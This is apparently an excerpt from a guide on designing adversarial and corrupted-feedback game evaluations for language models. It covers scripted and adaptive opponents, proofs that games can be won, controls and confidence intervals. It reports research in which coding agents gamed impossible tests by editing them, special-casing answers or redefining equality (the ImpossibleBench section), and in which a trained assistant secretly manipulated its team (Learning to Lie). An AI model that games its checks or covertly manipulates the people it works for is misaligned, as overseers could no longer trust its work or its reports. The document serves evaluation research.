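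### Fixed, scripted and adaptive opponents

A fixed opponent makes the same moves whatever the player does. A scripted opponent follows written rules, so it can respond predictably to the player. An adaptive opponent uses what it has seen to look for weaknesses.

In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), a model decides over ten rounds how much money to send to an opponent that follows a scripted rule. The tester can change the rule, or what the model knows about it, and leave everything else the same.

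Another language model can serve as an adaptive opponent. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), GPT-5.4 mini chooses questions for a system that answers with GPT-5.4. It sees the system's past decisions and tries to make the system accept wrong answers and reject right ones. The paper describes this opponent as realistic but not the strongest possible, so a system that holds out against it might still fail against a stronger one.

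Researchers can also train an opponent. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant secretly works against the human team it belongs to. It learns how the team's trust changes and uses this to manipulate the group's decisions. The researchers later replayed the assistant's right and wrong answers to language models, which had to decide how much influence to give each team member. They could do this because the assistant chose when to attack based on past answers, not on how much influence it received.

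The attacks harmed the language models too. The two that reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were the most vulnerable, although DeepSeek-R1 had the best results overall. The replay made a trained opponent as repeatable as a fixed one. But the assistant had learned from people's trust, so an opponent trained against language models might do more damage.

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) applies hostile conditions to a trust game and to a two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown rewards. An opponent that controls the rewards in a bandit task needs a limit, such as having to give both options the same number of rewards. Otherwise it could withhold every reward, and no player could do well.

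| Opponent | Cost | Repeatability | Comparing players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Low, since the tester writes or records the moves once | Exact | Easy, because everyone faces the same moves |
| Scripted | Some programming, but cheap to run | Exact if the harness saves any random choices | Fair, because everyone faces the same rules |
| Adaptive language model | Model calls throughout every game | Approximate, and the provider may change the model | Needs the same model and prompt, and many games |
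| Trained program | Expensive to train, then often cheap to run | Good if training has stopped | Fair unless the opponent trains separately against each player |

Tournaments make comparisons especially difficult. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (Chen, Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tests 52 models in Squid Game, a knockout contest with six levels. In the fourth level, marbles, players write questions to stump each other. On average, 91% of players survived this level in the usual order, but only half did when it came first. A player's result therefore depends on when it plays a level and which opponents remain.

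The opponents weren't always demanding either, and an adaptive opponent can be weaker than a well-written script. Nearly all the models were better at answering questions than at writing ones that other models got wrong, so the questions did little to separate the best players.

The fairest approach is to have every player face the same set of opponents and to report the results against each opponent separately. In Rada and Lisý's Connect Four games, the results reversed completely between opponents, which an average score would have hidden.

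### When a test measures refusal instead of play

In Squid Game's final level, the defender answers a safety question by choosing from a list that includes harmful options. The attacker then tries to persuade it to switch to a harmful one, and the defender chooses again. The two models also swap roles so that neither benefits from having the easier role, but this doesn't make the contest a test of strategy.

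The same safety training can help a model as a defender and hurt it as an attacker. A defender trained to reject harmful options can win without any plan, while an attacker trained not to write manipulative messages can lose by refusing to take part. Chen and colleagues present the final as a test of safety, but the overall winner of the tournament also has to pass levels that test coding, debating and reasoning, and isn't necessarily the best player at any of them.

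A tester can keep the attacker and defender roles but use a harmless task, such as persuading the other player to open the wrong box. Refusals then affect the result less, and the game's payoffs determine which choice was better.

The coffee market comes closer to this, because prices determine what counts as a loss. But a seller that believes an invented legal price limit may accept a loss to obey the law. Telling the seller in both the ordinary and hostile versions that no outside rule limits the price would help show whether this happened. If the losses then disappeared, they probably came from a false belief about the rules rather than poor bargaining.

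Hostile wording can cause refusals in any game, as the Mystery Blocksworld prompts did with Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the harness should count refusals separately here too. But leaving them out of the score can mislead, because a model might refuse mostly on the hardest boards and so appear to play better with hostile wording. To measure the effect on play, the tester can compare moves only on boards where the model answered both with and without the hostile wording, and report the refusal rate alongside.

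## Proving that the game can still be won

A loss is evidence of poor play only if a better player could have won. Suppose a prize is placed at random behind one of two doors, and the player opens one without any clue. No strategy wins more than half of these games on average. If the tester forgets to place the prize, every player scores zero. The harness records an ordinary loss in both cases, so a tester who has altered a game can easily mistake these unavoidable losses for poor play.

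### Three ways to check

The most general check is a proof that some strategy wins whatever the hidden details are. The proof covers every instance of that kind of game, including ones the harness hasn't generated yet.

A tester can also write a solver, a program that plays the game, but it must have only the information the player gets. A program that can look behind the two doors wins every time, which shows that a winning move exists but not that a player could find it.

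A fair solver for Turing Machine would start with a list of every possible combination of active criteria and mapping, up to 2,592 in the earlier example with four cards. After each answer, it would cross out the combinations inconsistent with it. It would submit a code once all the remaining combinations led to that code. If the solver wins within the limits for every combination on the list, the game is winnable. If it loses, a better choice of queries might still have won. In the puzzle from Zatu's guide, for example, the machine took eight tests and the writer took four. Only a search through all possible strategies can show that none of them works.

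Human wins are the simplest evidence that a game can be won, if people had the same information and limits as the model. The best human player in TurnBench won all 45 Nightmare games, but the benchmark contains 270, so 225 remain unchecked. Zhang and colleagues also write that the harness may generate a new mapping when a game starts, so a model might not face the same mapping as the person who won. A proof that holds for every mapping would cover both the unchecked games and any new mappings.

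### Why shuffled verifiers don't make the game unwinnable

As in Zatu's puzzle, a player can confirm the correct code without knowing the mapping, because that code gets a PASS under every label. Any other code breaks at least one criterion and gets a FAIL under the label mapped to that criterion. A player who tests codes one by one will therefore eventually find the correct one.

Testing one code against every verifier with this slow method takes two rounds. If 124 codes fail, the last one must be right, so 248 rounds are always enough. TurnBench's prompts set no limit on rounds, so every Nightmare game is winnable in principle. A tester who allowed only ten rounds would need a solver to show that a faster strategy exists. A limit on cost or conversation length can also limit the number of rounds, even if the rules don't mention it.

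The proof depends on a one-to-one mapping, in which each criterion has exactly one label. If the harness instead picked a criterion for each label separately, two labels could lead to the same criterion, leaving another criterion with no label. In the earlier game with the secret code 241, if no label led to "purple is the smallest digit", the code 142 would pass under every label and still be wrong. It meets the other three criteria because yellow is 4, there are no 3s, and blue is less than yellow. With four verifiers, separate picks would leave out at least one criterion in about 91% of games.

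TurnBench's mapping is probably one-to-one, although the prompt never states this outright. The instructions allow players to submit a code once it has passed every verifier, which would be bad advice if the mapping could omit a criterion. People also won 94.2% of the games on average, which would have been difficult if most games omitted a criterion. Anyone building a similar game can have the harness confirm that each criterion appears exactly once.

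The mapping does give the player more to find out. A yes/no answer that halves the possibilities provides one bit of information. Since *n* verifiers can come in *n*! orders, an unknown order adds at most log₂(*n*!) bits:

| Verifiers | Possible orders | Extra bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 720 | 9.5 |

Each PASS or FAIL provides at most one bit, so an ideal player would need roughly five to ten extra queries to recover a whole mapping. Real players may need more because queries rarely split the possibilities evenly, or fewer because part of the mapping is often enough. People in TurnBench used six more queries per win in Nightmare mode than in Classic mode. The models had no query limit, so they didn't lose for lack of available information.

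### Games that need no queries

A game can also be so easy to win by other means that a win doesn't show the skill the tester had in mind. Hurd and Hurd (2024), in *The Game Turing Machine*, calculated how much a player can work out from the cards before the first query. Their main example has four cards:

- Card A: the three digits add up to less than 6, exactly 6 or more than 6.
- Card B: blue, yellow or purple is 1.
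- Card C: one particular digit is less than, equal to or greater than 4.
- Card D: one particular digit is less than, equal to or greater than another.

Cards A and B have three criteria each. Cards C and D have nine each because the player doesn't know which digits they refer to. That gives 3 × 3 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations, and Hurd and Hurd's program tested all 125 codes against each combination.

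No code fits 489 of the combinations. For example, blue can't be greater than 4 if the digits add up to less than 6. Another 162 combinations fit between 2 and 14 codes, which breaks the rule that only one code can be right. The remaining 78 combinations each fit exactly one code, but some share the same code, so only 27 codes are possible.

The board game also requires every card to be necessary. If the digits add up to 6 and purple is 4, the code has to be 114, whatever the other two cards check. Those two cards would be unnecessary, so the rule excludes this combination. Applying the rule throughout reduces the 27 codes to nine. All nine give the same answer on card C, so there is no reason to query that verifier.

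Hurd and Hurd repeated the analysis for the 20 games in the rulebook. In four, only one code remained, so a perfectly logical player could win without making any queries. In five more, two codes remained, and one query would be enough to tell them apart. The example above was the hardest of the 20 by this measure.

These deductions use only the cards on display, so they work as well in Nightmare mode. A player who can narrow the possible codes to one from the cards alone doesn't need the verifiers, so it doesn't matter whether their labels are true. A win in such a game is evidence of good reasoning, but not of the ability to use feedback or cope with a hidden mapping.

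Hurd and Hurd note that people can't realistically do all these calculations in their heads. A language model that can write and run code could do them in seconds, so the same game might test feedback for a person but not for a model. TurnBench's prompt also includes only a weaker version of the last rule, that no two verifiers provide redundant information. The four criteria that lead to 114 are all different, so a TurnBench player might have to keep that code on the list.

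A tester can run this analysis on every game before using it and set aside those with only one or two possible codes. The tester can also let the player see the cards but not query anything, and measure how often deduction alone is enough to win.

### How many lies a player can withstand

False answers are more likely than shuffled labels to make a game unwinnable. In the Rényi–Ulam game, one player thinks of a number and the other tries to find it by asking yes/no questions, but the first player may lie a limited number of times. The game shows how many extra questions a player needs to make up for false answers.

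Suppose there are *N* possible numbers, *q* questions and at most *k* lies. The player can be certain of finding the number only if

*N* × [C(*q*, 0) + C(*q*, 1) + … + C(*q*, *k*)] ≤ 2^*q*

Here C(*q*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *q* answers are lies, so the sum in brackets counts every possible pattern of lies, including no lies. Each combination of a number and a pattern produces its own series of answers. Two different numbers must never produce the same series, or the player couldn't tell them apart. There are only 2^*q* possible series of *q* yes/no answers, so there can't be more than 2^*q* combinations.

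With a million numbers and no lies, 19 questions are too few because they allow only 524,288 series of answers. Twenty questions allow 1,048,576, which is enough. If one answer may be a lie, each number can produce 25 different series of answers to 24 questions, one with no lie and 24 with a single lie. A million numbers then require 25 million series, but 24 questions allow only about 16.8 million (2²⁴). The player therefore needs at least 25 questions, which allow about 33.6 million series when 26 million are required.

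In this case, 25 questions are also enough. The player writes the possible numbers in binary, which takes 20 digits, and asks about each digit of the secret number. Five more questions each ask whether a certain group of those digits contains an even number of 1s. The player chooses the groups so that a lie in any of the 25 answers causes a different pattern of mismatches. Five checks can produce 32 patterns, and the player needs only 26, one for each possible lie and one for no lie. This is a Hamming code, which engineers use to correct errors in computer memory.

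The same formula gives minimums for more lies, and for the 125 codes in Turing Machine:

| Lies allowed | Questions for a million numbers, at least | Questions for 125 codes, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 7 |
| 1 | 25 | 11 |
| 2 | 29 | 14 |
| 3 | 33 | 17 |

These figures assume that the player can ask about any group of numbers. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) treats the Rényi–Ulam game as one of the simplest cases of a general problem, in which a learner identifies a hidden function by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Many games restrict the inputs or what the outputs reveal. Turing Machine allows only the checks on its cards, which can raise the number of queries needed, but the cards can also rule out most codes in advance, which lowers it. A tester can use the formula for a quick first estimate and then check the actual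 game with a solver.

The possibility of even one lie would also undermine the proof for Nightmare mode, because a code could appear to pass every verifier when it actually fails one. If at most one answer can be false, the player can solve this by testing the code twice under each label, since two passes under the same label can't both be lies. The final check then takes 8 to 12 queries instead of 4 to 6.

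The coin puzzle with the faulty balance comes very close to the limit of what ten weighings can distinguish. With 100 coins and ten possible positions for the false result, there are 1,000 cases, and ten weighings can produce 1,024 sequences of results.

If there is no limit on lies, no player can work out the number, however skilled they are or however many questions they ask. Any series of answers is compatible with any number, because the answers that don't fit could all be lies.

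Some limits on lying are too weak to make the game winnable. *The Local Lemma is asymptotically tight for SAT* (Gebauer, Szabó and Tardos, 2010) connects its results to a search problem that limits only the number of consecutive lies. Suppose the secret number is either 1 or 2, and the answerer may never lie twice in a row. The answerer can alternate between answers that point to 1 and answers that point to 2. Whichever number is correct, every second answer is a lie, so the answerer never breaks the rule and the player never learns the number.

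When errors are random, the tester should compare players with the best achievable score instead of with 100%, because an unlucky run of errors can defeat any player. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, and the player needs seven correct answers to identify one of 125 codes. A player who asks each question once gets all seven right 48% of the time. Asking each question three times and going with the majority raises this to 82% and takes 21 questions. Asking five times raises it to 94% but takes 35. If the game allows only 21 questions, a score of 82% may reflect excellent play.

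### River crossings that nobody could make

A well-known dispute about language models' reasoning involved puzzles that were unwinnable by accident. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on progressively larger puzzles. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people for larger ones.

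The models' scores fell to zero as the puzzles grew, which Shojaee and colleagues interpreted as a collapse of reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so every model had to fail them.

Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent. From such a position, a boat for three can carry either one actor-agent pair or all the agents from one bank, if there are no more than three of them. Any other useful load would leave an actor with other agents but not their own.

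With five pairs, three agents can cross together to join their actors, leaving two complete pairs behind. One pair then brings the boat back, and the three agents now on the starting bank can cross together. With six pairs, the same trip leaves three pairs behind. When one pair brings the boat back, the starting bank has four agents, one too many for the boat. Taking a pair across and bringing a pair back only leads back to the same position.

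Researchers had long known about this limit. *LLM+AL* (2025) cites a 1998 collection of variations on the related puzzle of missionaries and cannibals, in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank. With a boat that holds three, five of each can cross but six can't. The actors' puzzle has stricter rules, so any crossing that is impossible in the missionaries' puzzle is also impossible for the actors and their agents.

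*River Crossing Problems* (2018) shows how to find out whether a river-crossing puzzle can be solved, by listing every position. With four missionaries, four cannibals and a boat for two, there are 26 permitted positions. The starting position is in a group of 11 that can all be reached from one another, and the final position is in a separate group of 11. No legal move connects the two groups, so the crossing is impossible. A program can run this check on a small puzzle almost instantly.

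Lawsen also wrote that the models received zero for correctly recognising unsolvable problems. The comment quotes no River Crossing answer in which a model recognised that a puzzle was unsolvable, and a model could instead have failed by proposing illegal moves. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had intended the comment as a joke and described it as full of errors, but the objection about six pairs is correct.

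In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They replied that their main finding still held, because most models' performance collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 crossings. This is a good defence of their conclusion about the models they tested, but a less satisfactory correction, because they call the larger puzzles "less suitable" for testing planning without saying plainly that the original versions had no solution.

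Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossings, ten times each. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three. Because the researchers used a different model, their results don't refute the earlier failures at three pairs. They do show an ability that the original design would have concealed. Even a model that could solve every solvable puzzle would have dropped to zero at six pairs, which would have looked like a limit of its reasoning.

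The results also show that a larger puzzle isn't always harder. With a boat for four, the player can repeatedly send two pairs across and bring one pair back. *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (2022) gives such a solution, which takes 2*n* − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. This solution is long but repetitive, whereas four or five pairs with a boat for three have very few legal ways across. Changing the boat's size to keep large puzzles solvable therefore also changes the kind of difficulty.

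Later researchers have adopted this check. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) confirmed which combinations of boat size and number of pairs have solutions, and used a four-person boat to keep puzzles with up to ten pairs solvable.

### Games that are impossible on purpose

An unwinnable game can be useful if the tester knows that it is unwinnable, because a win then suggests that the player broke the rules. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies this idea to programming. Each task has a description of what the program should do and tests that check whether it does. *ImpossibleBench* uses a language model to change the tests so that they contradict the description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime.

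The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A program that follows the description should fail the altered test, so *ImpossibleBench* counts every pass as cheating. Some agents edited the tests anyway. Others wrote programs that gave a special answer to the altered test, counted how often the test had called them, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

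The benchmark uses two kinds of contradiction. A one-off change replaces the expected answer in one test, and a conflicting change adds a second test with a different expected answer to the same question. On large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a one-off change and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On short programming problems with a one-off change, it passed only 2.9%.

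On short problems with conflicting tests, the strictest prompt, which told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt told the agent to pass all the tests, so an agent that cheated was partly following instructions. That instruction can't fully explain the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time even with a prompt that didn't mention passing the tests. The strictest prompt may have helped mainly by giving the agent an honest way to finish.

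Proving that a game is impossible takes as much care as proving that it can be won. Two tests that require different answers from the same function contradict each other. A one-off change is less certain to make the task impossible, since an honest program might still pass a badly altered test. For the large projects, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original correct solution and on a version with no changes. They removed the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting ones that either version passed. This catches many mistakes, but a different honest solution could still pass. The short problems had no standard solutions, so the researchers didn't check them this way.

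When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs that tried to handle unexpected cases. An agent can't tailor its program to a test it hasn't seen, so some of these passes may have been honest. That is a reason to read the winning attempts before calling them all cheating.

A tester could apply the same idea to the board game Turing Machine by setting two criteria that can't both be true, such as "blue is even" and "blue is odd", and letting the player report that no code fits. That report gives an honest player a way to finish the game. A recorded win points to tampering or a fault in the harness. The tester should mix these games with winnable ones, so that a player can't do well by always reporting that no code fits, and should score the two kinds separately.

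## Choosing controls and playing enough games

A player may lose a winnable game because of the disturbance, a longer prompt, a harder puzzle or bad luck. A matched control differs from the nightmare condition only in the disturbance, so prompt length and puzzle difficulty can't explain a difference in results between the two. Playing more games reduces the effect of luck.

### Changing one thing at a time

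The simplest precaution is to use the same games in every condition. In Turing Machine, that means keeping the same secret codes, cards and active criteria and changing only the mapping. If the feedback is false, the tester should also fix the false answers in advance. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, which gave 14 models faulty search results. They assigned each question one wrong answer, and another model worked it into whatever pages the agent's search returned. Agents that searched differently therefore met the same false answer. Some agents might never meet it, so they counted only the runs in which it appeared.

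Comparing TurnBench's Classic and Nightmare modes changes more than the mapping, because the Nightmare prompt also has more to explain. Three further conditions, played with the same puzzles, would help separate the effects:

| Extra condition | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, with the mapping given in the prompt | Nightmare mode | The cost of having to discover the mapping |
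| Nightmare prompt, but every label matches its own card | Nightmare mode | The cost of taking labels at face value |
| Classic mode, plus an unrelated paragraph as long as the explanation of the shuffle | Classic mode | The cost of a longer prompt |

The second condition works because a player who ignores the warning will do well when the labels are right and badly when they are wrong, while a careful player should do about equally well in both cases. The prompt would have to say that the labels may be shuffled, because saying that they are shuffled would be false in this condition.

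*Reason to Play* (2026), a comparison of how models and people learn games, suggests using pairs of games that are identical except for one demand, and "lesion" games that remove a demand, for instance by showing all the rules from the start. *SciGame* (2026), in which players look for scientific laws, uses three conditions to separate prior knowledge from the use of evidence: the player gets no observations, a fixed set of four, or the chance to choose its own. When the laws were altered from the real ones, choosing its own observations raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 9.7% to 16.7% on one set of problems. On another set it reached only 1.7%, so altered rules can still defeat a current model.

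An experiment that adds text to a model's input needs a separate control for that text. Yang and colleagues attached a source label to false search results and told the models to take it into account. GPT-OSS-20B gave the false answer 81.4% of the time without a label, 69.5% with the label Reddit and 68.5% with the label Reuters. The model was responding to the presence of a label, or to the instruction about it, and hardly at all to the source. Without the Reuters result, the drop would have looked like sensible distrust of Reddit.

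Another of their comparisons changed too much at once. Six models repeated a false calculation 40.2% of the time when it came from a code tool and 1.8% of the time when the user supplied it. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the exchange ran, so the gap doesn't measure trust in tools alone.

A mid-game disturbance raises the same problem. In one condition of *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the game corrects an earlier observation after the player has relied on it, and the benchmark measures the drop in performance from the clean version. The correction also interrupts the player, so a control message that confirms an earlier observation would show how much of the drop comes from the interruption.

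Using the same prompt for every model can be unfair, because a prompt may suit one model better than another. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network on AI measurement, says that scoring should always be the same but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. A tester can follow this advice by tuning the prompt for each model in the clean condition, then keeping that prompt unchanged when adding the disturbance.

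### Checking that the player understood the rules

A player that overlooks a changed rule will fail even if it could have reasoned well under that rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem early on in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They altered 11 familiar kinds of task, for example by asking for sums in base 9 or swapping the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess. They paired each altered task with a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer depends on which rules apply.

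Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so the number after 8 is written 10. A model that answers 9 is still counting in base 10. Asking what comes after 3 would be useless, because the answer is 4 in both bases. For chess, the check was to ask where the knights and bishops start.

GPT-4 usually passed the checks and still did much worse on the altered tasks, which rules out simple misunderstanding as the main explanation. But passing a check doesn't guarantee that a model will apply the rule. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code that would draw objects upside down or on their side, with a line at the top of the picture as the check. GPT-4 moved the line correctly but often left the object upright.

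An altered rule can also make a task harder for a player who understands the rule. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who knows a melody in one key may have to recall it in that key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Familiarity also matters, since the models were better at sums in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. A tester who tries only one alteration can't tell how much of the drop in performance is specific to that alteration.

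A check for Nightmare mode could use the game with the secret code 241. The player proposes 343, and Verifier 1, whose card compares yellow with 4, returns PASS. The tester then asks whether yellow must be 4. The correct answer is yes in Classic mode and no in Nightmare mode. The tester should ask a fresh copy of the model with the same prompt, since asking during a game would remind the player of the shuffle. The tester should also ask several questions, because a guess at a yes/no question is right half the time.

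The altered games need checking as well. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) replaced the rules in mathematical problems with invented ones, and three PhD students reviewed 50 of the altered problems. They judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. If that holds for the whole set, even a perfect reasoner would fail about one problem in twenty.

### Whether to tell the player

A disclosed disturbance tests reasoning under stated uncertainty. The tester can work out how well an ideal player would do with the same information, and therefore how much of a loss was avoidable. The drawback is that a player who copes well after a warning might never have suspected a disturbance without it.

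An undisclosed disturbance tests whether the player notices the fault, which is closer to what happens when a real tool breaks. It is harder to score fairly, because trusting a source that has always been right is usually sensible and checking everything wastes moves. The game therefore has to contain some evidence of the fault, such as two answers that can't both be true, so that players aren't penalised for a reasonable decision.

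Even then, the win rate doesn't show how often the player noticed a fault, because a player can notice one and still act on the false answer. Yang and colleagues gave their models no warning. When Qwen3-235B, in thinking mode, gave a false result from the code tool as its answer, it mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 96% of those runs and the correct value in 64%. A tester who saw only the final answers would conclude that the model had been fooled.

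To separate false belief from ignorance, Yang and colleagues also analyzed just the questions that a model could answer correctly without the tool. On these, false search results still replaced the right answer 56% of the time on average. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 lost between 33% and 40% of their correct answers.

Warnings have helped less than one might expect. Labelling the false search results as having low reliability reduced their use by six models only from 75% to 70%. Other instructions affected how the models treated true results too:

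| Instruction | Accuracy with true search results | Use of false search results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Compare results with what you already know | 90.9% | 67.6% |
| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% |

The first instruction stopped more false answers, but it also seems to have made the models doubt true ones. A result from a disclosed condition is therefore specific to the wording of the instruction, which the tester should publish in full.

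A test needs the disclosed condition if it is for someone who will use an agent with a sensor of known reliability, and the undisclosed one if it is meant to show whether the agent would notice an unannounced tool failure. Running both on the same games takes more runs but shows how the warning affects the results.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model plays the same 100 games in four conditions. All the numbers in this example are invented.

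| Condition | Wins out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Clean | 80 |
| No feedback | 35 |
| Corrupted feedback, undisclosed | 20 |
| Corrupted feedback, disclosed | 55 |

Each pair of conditions answers a different question:

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and no feedback | 45 | How much true feedback helps |
| No feedback and undisclosed corruption | 15 | How much worse false feedback is than none |
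| Clean and undisclosed corruption | 60 | The total cost of corruption without a warning |
| Disclosed and undisclosed corruption | 35 | How much the warning helps |
| Disclosed corruption and no feedback | 20 | What a warned player still gains from unreliable feedback |
| Clean and disclosed corruption | 25 | The cost that remains despite the warning |

A tester who ran only the clean and undisclosed conditions would see a drop of 60 wins and might blame all of it on misplaced trust. The no-feedback condition, which Zhang, Wan and colleagues used in their search experiments, shows that losing the true information accounts for 45 of those wins and the false answers account for the other 15.

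The remaining 25 aren't all the player's fault either. If the best possible strategy wins only 70 games with disclosed corruption, at least 10 of the 25 were unavoidable, and the player won 15 fewer games than it could have.

Another useful condition would give the player true feedback with the same warning that it may be false. Suppose the model wins 72 of these games. The warning then reduces its wins by 8 when the feedback is true and increases them by 35 when the feedback is corrupted. The warning would increase total wins only if more than about 19% of games had corrupted feedback, since 0.19 × 35 is roughly equal to 0.81 × 8.

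### What 45 games can show

A different set of games would have given slightly different scores. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true win rate about 95% of the time. For small numbers of games, a good choice is the Wilson interval. If a player wins a share *p* of *n* games, and *z* is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

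(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Applied to the models' scores in TurnBench, from 270 Classic games and 45 Nightmare games, the formula gives these ranges:

| Model | Classic wins, of 270 | 95% interval | Nightmare wins, of 45 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 212 | 73.2–83.0% | 8 | 9.3–31.3% |
| o4-mini-high | 220 | 76.4–85.7% | 5 | 4.8–23.5% |
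| DeepSeek-R1 | 170 | 57.1–68.5% | 3 | 2.3–17.9% |

Every model's Classic interval lies well above its Nightmare interval, so chance doesn't explain the drop. The three Nightmare intervals overlap heavily, so TurnBench doesn't show which model is best at Nightmare mode.

The more common formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable with so few wins. It gives DeepSeek a range from −0.6% to 14%, which includes impossible negative win rates. For the 15 hard Nightmare games, all of which o4-mini-high lost, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, which would mean the model could never win. The Wilson interval for the same games runs from 0% to 20%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the common formula on simulated results. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian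 intervals, both of which take a few lines of code.

A tester can estimate in advance how many games a comparison needs. If the true Nightmare win rates were 17.8% for Gemini and 6.7% for DeepSeek, about 130 games each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even without pairing. TurnBench has enough Nightmare games for this, but the models played only a sixth of them. If o4-mini-high's true rate were 11.1%, detecting a difference between it and Gemini would take about 430 games each.

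### Comparing results game by game

Using the same games in both conditions also makes the statistics more sensitive, because the tester can compare the results one game at a time. In the invented example, the model won 35 games without feedback and 20 with undisclosed corruption. Suppose the individual games came out like this:

| | Won with corrupted feedback | Lost with corrupted feedback |
|---|---|---|
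| Won without feedback | 17 | 18 |
| Lost without feedback | 3 | 62 |

In 79 games the result was the same under both conditions, so these games don't help show which condition is harder. McNemar's test uses only the other 21. If the two conditions were equally hard, each of these 21 games would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would happen only about 0.15% of the time. An unpaired test comparing 35 wins with 20 would give roughly 2%, which is much weaker evidence from the same games.

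Pairing can't make up for very few wins. The most favourable case for ranking Gemini above DeepSeek in Nightmare mode would be that Gemini won the same three games as DeepSeek and five more. The games that only one of them won would then split 5 to 0. Five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, so even this case would miss the usual 5% threshold.

### Playing each game more than once

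A language model can win a game on one run and lose it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs average out the variation between runs, but only adding more questions reduces the variation from question choice.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the variance of a single result is 0.15, with 0.10 from variation between runs and 0.05 from differences between games. If 45 games are played once each, the standard error, or typical error in the average, is √(0.15/45), or 5.8 percentage points. Playing each game ten times reduces the variance from runs to 0.01 and the standard error to √(0.06/45), or 3.7 points. More runs of the same games cannot bring it below 3.3 points, because they don't reduce the variance from differences between games.

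The benefit is greatest when the tester also pairs the results. In Wang's example of a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Running each of 45 games ten times does not give 450 independent results, and treating them as independent would usually make the confidence interval too narrow. The tester can instead calculate the difference in win rate between conditions for each game, then repeatedly draw 45 games at random from the set, allowing repeats, and see how much the average difference varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples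 from the same model. In a game, the tester can do this by running the clean condition twice. If the analysis often finds a difference between the two runs, the analysis is faulty.

The appropriate width of the interval also depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The interval for a claim about these 45 games needs to allow only for variation between runs. If the claim is about Nightmare mode in general, the interval must also allow for the choice of games, so it will be wider.

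### Making many comparisons

The more comparisons a tester makes, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. Ranking nine models, for example, involves 36 pairwise comparisons. When *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) corrected for this in a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to combine such a correction with pairing when there are more than two models.

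The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The four conditions in the invented example allow six comparisons, so the threshold for each falls to about 0.8%. The paired result for false feedback against no feedback, at 0.15%, is below that threshold, but the unpaired result, at 2%, is not. A tester who cares about only one or two of the six comparisons can choose them before running the games and correct for those alone.

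## Setting human baselines, budgets and the harness

Testers often want to compare a model with people as well as with itself in another condition. The result depends on who the people were, how many moves each player could make and what the harness let the model remember. In one test on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with an unusually well-documented human baseline, the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

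### Games without instructions

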